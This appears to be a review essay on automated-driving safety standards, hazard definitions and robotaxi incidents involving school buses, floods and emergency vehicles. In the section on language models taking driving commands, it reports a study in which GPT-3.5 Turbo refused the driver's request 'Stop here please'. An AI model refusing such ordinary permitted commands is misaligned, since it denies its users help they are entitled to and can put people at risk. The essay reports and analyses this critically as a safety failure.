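*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers already have error rates and other target metrics for the AI component, derived from the accepted risk of the whole vehicle under the older standards. ISO 21448 suggests deriving them this way from Level 3 upwards but, according to the paper, is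 vague about how.

The gap matters less when a person is driving. Werling and colleagues give lane keeping as an example. A violent steering movement is uncontrollable, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents it without any AI. Drivers can usually correct the gentler errors that remain. Engineers might therefore accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and verify that rate by road-testing the complete vehicle, without setting a target for the network. At Level 3 the driver is no longer a reliable fallback, so the accepted rate is much lower and road tests would take too long. Engineers then have to test the components and calculate the vehicle's risk from the results.

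A simplified example shows what this can save. A car has three different sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss is then

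p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The totals do not show whether any misses coincided. If the second sensor's only miss happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the system failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the estimated rate. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method examines dependence separately. It then simulates many versions of each hazardous scenario with randomly drawn sensor errors, estimates the risk of injury, and checks which uncertainties affect that risk most.

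Werling and colleagues' criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is consistent with the document's stated scope, although BMW has an obvious interest in presenting its own method as the solution and they warn that their examples sacrifice realism. The document includes a clause on deriving AI safety requirements, with sections on restricting wrong outputs and choosing thresholds. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the inputs to this derivation include safety requirements that engineers have already allocated to the AI system. The clause helps with the steps after allocation, but the independence problem arises earlier, when engineers calculate what to allocate.

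### Estimating the charge of a battery

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. They did not need ISO 21448, because the function has no complex sensors. No instrument measures the charge directly, so the network infers it from voltage, current and temperature.

The dangerous error is an estimate of the battery's charge that is too low. If the estimate puts a nearly full battery at half charge, the battery controller may overcharge it, which can make the battery overheat and, in extreme cases, burn. The most severe hazard in the study is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

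The design pairs the network with a conventional monitor, which checks voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that would lead to overheating. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 to a high integrity level. If the monitor could catch every dangerous error, the network would need no safety requirements of its own. Skoglund and colleagues went through the usual failure modes of sensors and found three concerns that remained with the AI:

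- The system must notice during operation if the estimate oscillates or sticks at a plausible value.
- The network's output on test patterns must stay close to the expected values, so that engineers can find constant offsets and stuck signals.
- The system must recognise input values outside the permitted range and respond appropriately.

The experiment addressed the second concern. The researchers used a network that others had trained on six discharge cycles of one type of battery cell. Each input is a 64-bit number. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, then compared the network's estimates with those it made from undamaged data.

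Faults in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude caused large errors, while faults in most other bits had little effect. Voltage faults affected the estimate most, followed by current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs but changed the estimate least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect from the size of the disturbance. One faulty voltage bit had a significant effect only when the battery was below about 44% charge, so a test with a full battery would have missed it.

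These results show that the network is sensitive to faulty inputs, but they provide little evidence about the errors for which ISO/PAS 8800 is most needed. A stuck bit is a hardware fault, which ISO 26262 already covers. The experiment did not test how inaccurate the network's estimates become on an old or very cold battery when the inputs are correct. It also used discharge cycles, whereas the hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues left the evaluation of the monitor to later work. They also did not set a limit on how far off an estimate may be before charging becomes dangerous, so no result could count as a pass or a failure.

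### Language models that take driving commands

A large language model generates text in response to text. Unlike a pedestrian detector, it is usually something a carmaker buys ready-made. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined what this means for the standards. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's spoken command, passes it to a language model and runs the driving script that the model selects.

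They spoke the same 30 commands to the system with each of four models. The last column shows how often each model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule did.

| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
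| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 51 metres in 3.7 seconds. Feakins and colleagues place these delays under ISO 21448. The agreement figures are harder to interpret because the keyword rule is sometimes wrong, as when it responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the oldest of the four, and 30 commands are too few to show how often refusals occur. Feakins and colleagues claim only that such a failure is possible, which is enough to include it in a safety analysis.

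They class the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as AI behaviour that is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues complain that the document has only a few short sections on the subject. In the August 2024 draft, the annex section called "Alignment of intention" took up about a page. ISO's suggested methods include adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, robustness testing and reward modelling, in which developers train the model further on feedback about its answers.

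A carmaker that buys access to a closed model can test it and give it written instructions, but has little control over its training. The root cause of the refusal presumably lies in that training. The carmaker cannot trace the causal chain that far, because it cannot inspect the training data, and it cannot correct them either. It can still choose another model or catch the error afterwards, for instance with a conventional rule that makes the car always obey the word "stop".

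Every driver expects a car to stop on request, and engineers can write that as a requirement and test it like any other, so a longer treatment of human values would probably not have helped with this failure. More detailed guidance would help with commands whose intent is unclear. For example, when the driver remarked that the vehicle in front was weird, three of the models changed lanes and one adjusted the speed.

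### Retraining after release

Under ISO/PAS 8800's clause on measures during operation, manufacturers are to collect data from cars in use, evaluate the risk that these data reveal, and regularly re-examine the argument that the AI system is safe. Skoglund and colleagues explain that an AI system needs this even if nobody changes it, because its training data represent only the conditions under which engineers collected them. The manufacturer therefore has to check that those conditions still hold. For example, a charge estimator trained on new cells may become less accurate as the battery ages.

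Monitors in the car can supply some of the data. Yang and Wang built one that checks whether a detector's output meets the 90% requirement described above. In 100 simulated scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the requirement 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of the violations. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few trials, however, the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, which would be far too high for a monitor that triggers an emergency stop.

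In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang know about these cases because the simulator recorded which objects were present. On a public road, the monitor would have logged nothing. A manufacturer that retrains its detector on logged violations will therefore mainly reduce the kinds of error that the monitor already detects. Collisions, near misses and a second kind of sensor can reveal some of the errors it misses.

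ISO/PAS 8800 lists re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment in a single heading. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the document requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it goes back into operation. This is sensible because a retrained network may miss people whom the old one detected. Engineers can run the new version on the old test recordings with little effort, except for any recordings they have since used for training.

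The rule largely rules out cars that learn while driving. If the network adjusted its weights after every journey, each adjustment would produce a modified system that nobody had approved. Chen and colleagues list continuous learning from real-world data as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, but this is compatible with renewed approval only if the learning happens at the manufacturer. The cars collect data, engineers retrain and test the model, and all the cars receive the same approved version. A manufacturer could perhaps let a car adjust a single setting, such as a confidence threshold, within a range that engineers had tested in advance, but nobody can test every combination of millions of weights.

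## Proposals to define hazards without reference to malfunction

ISO/PAS 8800 adds no new definition of a hazard, and ISO 21448 bases its own on the undefined term "hazardous behaviour". Some engineers instead start from the damage they want to prevent and treat anything that could lead to it as a hazard or risk, including a car that does exactly what its designers wanted. Salay and colleagues urged ISO to move toward this approach in 2017. The main alternatives are an analysis method called STPA, the standard UL 4600, and a set of definitions that Koopman and Widen proposed in 2024.

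### Losses and unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that the aerospace and car industries have adopted it widely. Neither STPA's definition of a *loss* nor the definition of a hazard in Sassofia's training slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), mentions malfunction. A loss can be an injury, property damage, pollution or mission failure. The slides define a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to an accident "together with a particular set of worst-case environment conditions".

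This definition is close to the one under which an airliner's routine flight would be a hazard. Read literally, it would also make driving past parked vans at 50 km/h a hazard, because a child could run out. Analysts therefore have to limit the list of hazards to states that the design should prevent, but they can choose these by looking at what happens to people instead of taking them from a specification.

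Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. For the emergency-braking function SMIRK, they might go as follows:

1. The team defines the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury to anyone on the road. One hazard is that the car is approaching a pedestrian and no longer has room to stop. Another is that it slows too sharply for the driver behind.
2. The team draws the control structure. Both the driver and the braking module can apply the brakes. The driver watches the road, while the module depends on the radar, the pedestrian detector and the safety cage. The manufacturer sets the detector's confidence threshold and receives complaints from customers.
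3. The team looks for unsafe control actions, using the four kinds in the table below.
4. For each unsafe action, the team looks for scenarios that would explain it.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example in SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The module does not brake for a pedestrian whom the driver has not noticed |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The module brakes fully for a traffic cone, with a car close behind |
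| Too early, too late or out of order | At 50 km/h, the module first brakes 10 metres from the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The module releases the brakes because the detector has lost the pedestrian for a few images |

A HAZOP team would produce a similar table from its guide words, but it looks for departures from the design intent, while an STPA team also records unsafe actions that follow the design. For example, if SMIRK's safety cage rejects an image of a person on an electric unicycle, the module does not brake, as its designers specified. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes STPA as a response to unsafe interactions between components that each function correctly.

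In the fourth step of STPA, the reasons for not braking could include a broken radar cable, a dark coat at dusk, the safety cage, and a driver who waits because the car has always braked before. Engineers using the ISO standards would divide these causes between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An STPA team lists them together and can add the manufacturer's decision to raise the confidence threshold after complaints about ghost braking.

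Graubohm and colleagues take a similar approach when they start from deviations from the car's desired motion. They compare the two starting points using sets. Let P_M be the potentially hazardous scenarios that engineers get by combining malfunctions with traffic scenes, P_D the scenarios they get by combining deviations with the same scenes, and f the step that identifies the hazards in each set. Then

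f(P_M) ⊆ f(P_D)

So engineers who start from deviations find every hazard they would have found by starting from malfunctions, and perhaps others, because some deviations may not be caused by any single malfunction. This method depends on a good description of the desired behaviour. If the description allows 50 km/h past the parked vans, a car doing 50 km/h does not deviate from it.

STPA sets no limit on how often an unsafe action may occur. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. For SMIRK, STPA might produce the constraint that the module must brake for every pedestrian in the car's path. Every learned detector would eventually break this constraint, so engineers still need an acceptance criterion like those in ISO 21448. *RL-STPA* adds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but must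 be reinterpreted for trained networks. For example, an analyst can read a programmed controller's code to see when it would withhold the brakes, but would have to run tests to learn this about a trained one.

### Total risk and the safety case

UL 4600, the American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also covers more than injuries to people. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, summarise its definitions. A *loss* is a "substantive adverse outcome", including damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of an animal or a person. *Risk* combines the probability and severity of a loss event. A vehicle is *safe* if the risk remaining after all safety measures is acceptable for the item as a whole, "as defined by the safety case".

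Manufacturers who follow ISO 26262 usually reduce the risk of each hazard to a reasonable level and then consider the system safe. Koopman and Widen note that the standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. Suppose a driverless car has 200 hazards and engineers reduce each to one occurrence in 10 million hours of driving. Together, the hazards occur once in 50,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, one of the hazards would then occur about every 40 hours. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks.

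The standard also accounts for the possibility that the estimate at release is wrong. Manufacturers have to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements of whether the vehicle is as safe on the road as they claimed, and improve the vehicle when they find new risks. Like the monitoring in ISO 21448, this tracking helps with the heavy tail of rare hazards only after release.

The main weakness of UL 4600 is that the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it. The standard gives them long lists of points to consider, but a manufacturer could still argue that a robotaxi blocking a street causes no substantive loss.

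### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen think total risk alone is not enough to judge a vehicle by. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, deaths would fall to 50, but 40 of those killed would be pedestrians. Pedestrians could reasonably object to this technology despite the lower total.

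They therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, each "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements". One constraint might limit total risk, while others might forbid shifting risk onto pedestrians or require the car to obey traffic law. A safety case must show that the vehicle meets all of them.

| | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
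|---|---|---|---|
| Damage that counts | Injury to people | Also damage to property or the environment, and injury to animals | Also damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities" |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of a loss event | Probability of a loss, "or pattern of losses", and its importance to stakeholders |
| Safe enough when | No risk from malfunctions is unreasonable | The safety case shows that the item's overall risk is acceptable | The safety case shows that the vehicle meets every safety constraint |

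Koopman and Widen extend hazard analysis to all safety constraints without redefining "hazard". Engineers can then no longer leave out a danger just because it involves no malfunction.

They also remove the words "for a given application in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. In a conventional car, the driver decides whether the weather or the road is suitable. A driverless car has to make that decision itself and respond acceptably if conditions change suddenly. This is difficult for a learned component, which may not detect that conditions differ from those it was trained for. If its training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, it might not recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person.

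### Incidents with little or no malfunction

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but still struck the pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash, so on the narrow reading of ISO 26262, the robotaxi malfunctioned only if a fault caused it to lose track of the pedestrian.

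An STPA team would list pulling over as a control action and ask when it could cause harm, which might have led them to think of a person under the car. Koopman and Widen report that the company tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event. They object that a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person. Engineers could write this as a constraint and test it. But ISO 21448 also covers the accident, because the car's behaviour injured someone, so the accident alone does not show that a wider definition is needed.

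Robotaxis that block fire crews provide a stronger case. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. Stopping reduces the car's own risk of a crash but may delay a fire engine on its way to people in a burning building. ISO's definition of harm does not exclude injuries caused by such a delay, but engineers who rate the severity of a stationary car's behaviour will mostly consider people in or near the car.

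Koopman and Widen treat obstructing the emergency services as a loss in itself. They suggest a rule that the car must leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its lights or siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software estimates.

In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent robotaxi operators a letter, which Stumpf quotes in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases" and that driverless cars had driven into them, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called a vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". Under ISO 21448, a failure to recognise a flare is a performance insufficiency if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, but a car that recognises everything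 and still stops in the wrong place is harder to classify.

The programmed rolling stops that led to a recall are an even clearer case of behaviour without malfunction. Koopman and Widen suppose that a study found fewer rear-end collisions with rolling stops and therefore a lower total risk. The system would pass a test based on total risk, but they think many people would still consider the risk unreasonable because the manufacturer had automated a breach of traffic law. If the car ignored a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the breach could also make someone liable for negligent driving.

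A car can also perceive a danger correctly and respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This reduces how often a car encounters floodwater but does not help one caught in a sudden downpour. Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include that kind of situation.

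### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the investigators wanted to know how the system was designed to comply with school-bus laws as well as how it performed. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents were likely to have occurred.

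Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive on when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, and these had not previously caused this behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted the movements of other road users differently. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road.

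It is hard to identify a faulty part here. Waymo did not report that the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones, and keeping out of a bus's way is normally desirable. An assessor could still call the combination a systematic fault. An STPA team would not need to decide whether it was one, because moving off while the stop arm is out is a control action given too early. Nobody was hit, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, but the recall report still treats it as a defect in all of the vehicles.

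Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

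Whether this was a malfunction of the item depends on whether the item includes the assistant. Koopman and Widen count an autonomous vehicle's support infrastructure as part of the item but accept that ISO 26262 allows other interpretations. In STPA, the assistant is another controller, so analysts would examine what the assistant could see and how much time they had to answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

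NHTSA has since opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. In the Austin incident, a prediction method and a remote assistant's answer led to the same dangerous act, so correcting one cause did not remove the hazard. This is why it helps to define the hazard by behaviour.

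### Unreasonable risk in American law

NHTSA can act if a vehicle does not comply with the federal safety standards or has, in the agency's words as quoted by Koopman and Widen, "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". The federal standards mostly contain tests for conventional safety features, so cases about driving software usually depend on whether there is a defect.

ISO 26262 also uses the term "unreasonable risk", which it defines as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition is broad enough to cover many of the objections that Koopman and Widen raise. However, engineers who follow ISO 26262 apply the test only to hazards caused by malfunctions, whereas the regulator does not need to find a malfunction first. For example, the field for the cause of the defect is blank in Waymo's recall reports on school buses and flooded roads.

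The recall documents connect each defect to a physical danger. For example, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) says the defect increases the risk of a crash. The recalls therefore support removing malfunction from the definition but provide less support for including every social harm. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without endangering anyone nearby would be a harder case. Morrison's letter suggests that the agency regards such a car as a safety problem and is prepared to use its enforcement powers.

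A regulator does not have to accept that a car is safe because a human driver would have done worse. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

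NHTSA is nevertheless investigating the car's "intended behavior" near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The intended speed mattered a great deal in this case. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any initial speed below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The comparison with a human driver starts both at the same speed, so it does not show whether 17 mph was appropriate there.

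### Objections to wider definitions

The most practical objection is that constraints can conflict. Waymo's recalled software was supposed to wait for school buses and also avoid obstructing them. Another recall followed after seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy in both recalls included changing which consideration takes priority.

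Koopman and Widen require a vehicle to meet all its constraints but do not propose a general rule for ranking them. They accept that cars sometimes have to depart from normal road practice, for example to make room for an emergency vehicle. A constraint to obey traffic law therefore needs exceptions, and engineers have to write them before knowing every situation in which the exceptions will apply.

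An absolute constraint can also be impossible to meet. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that rules based on an absolute idea of safety could leave developers in legal uncertainty or keep automated vehicles off the road, because some risk always remains. Waymo says its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week. If they met 5,000 a week and wrongly passed one in 10,000, they would break the law about once every two weeks. Koopman and Widen's definition allows constraints that limit a rate, but somebody has to decide how many violations are tolerable, as with the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448.

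Wide definitions can also make it less clear who is responsible. The possible contributors to the 12 January incident included the car, the remote assistant, the people who designed the question and Waymo's earlier software update. Koopman and Widen count a loss regardless of who was at fault. This suits an investigation, but a supplier of pedestrian detectors needs to know which losses it is supposed to prevent. ISO 26262 addresses this by assigning requirements to the elements of an item. An STPA team can do something similar by giving each controller its own constraints, although a supplier may be responsible for only part of a controller.

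A very wide definition of loss also makes priorities harder to see. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on the theory behind STPA, lists damage to a company's reputation and a delayed product launch as losses alongside deaths. Koopman and Widen would let engineers assign some losses a very low severity. This makes the list manageable, but engineers must then judge which losses matter, a judgement already built into a narrow definition.

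The remaining objection is that a manufacturer cannot analyse everything a vehicle does to society. If robotaxis attract passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars, road deaths could rise even if each robotaxi drives as well as a person. Braking requirements do not address this problem, or the question of whether companies should test immature technology in the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Eleven of the 74 incidents reported by the city's fire department were in or near the district.

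Koopman and Widen agree that a full analysis of such effects is usually beyond a safety team's scope and resources. They would address the effects by limiting vehicle behaviour, for example with a rule that robotaxis avoid a street where another has become stuck. This works for known and local effects, but a city or regulator would be better placed to set limits for public transport or the choice of test districts. The proposal leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and whose requirements prevail when stakeholders disagree.

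Koopman and Widen argue against relying on the flexibility of ISO's existing definitions, although a critic could say that "unintended behaviour" and "valid societal moral concepts" can already cover most of these incidents. They say that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and that a standard should be clear without outside guidance. The argument is persuasive for ISO 26262, where a narrow reading of malfunction would let a manufacturer ignore what a fault-free detector misses. But it also applies to their own proposal, because a manufacturer that writes its own safety case can save money by recognising few stakeholders and constraints. An independent assessor or a regulator would need to check which ones the manufacturer had included.

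The proposals would introduce the wider definitions in UL 4600 first. ISO 26262 could keep its narrower ones, provided that a team using the wider definitions could still comply with it. Engineers working on a brake controller could then continue to analyse malfunctions, while the safety case for the whole vehicle would cover situations such as a blocked fire engine or a stopped school bus.
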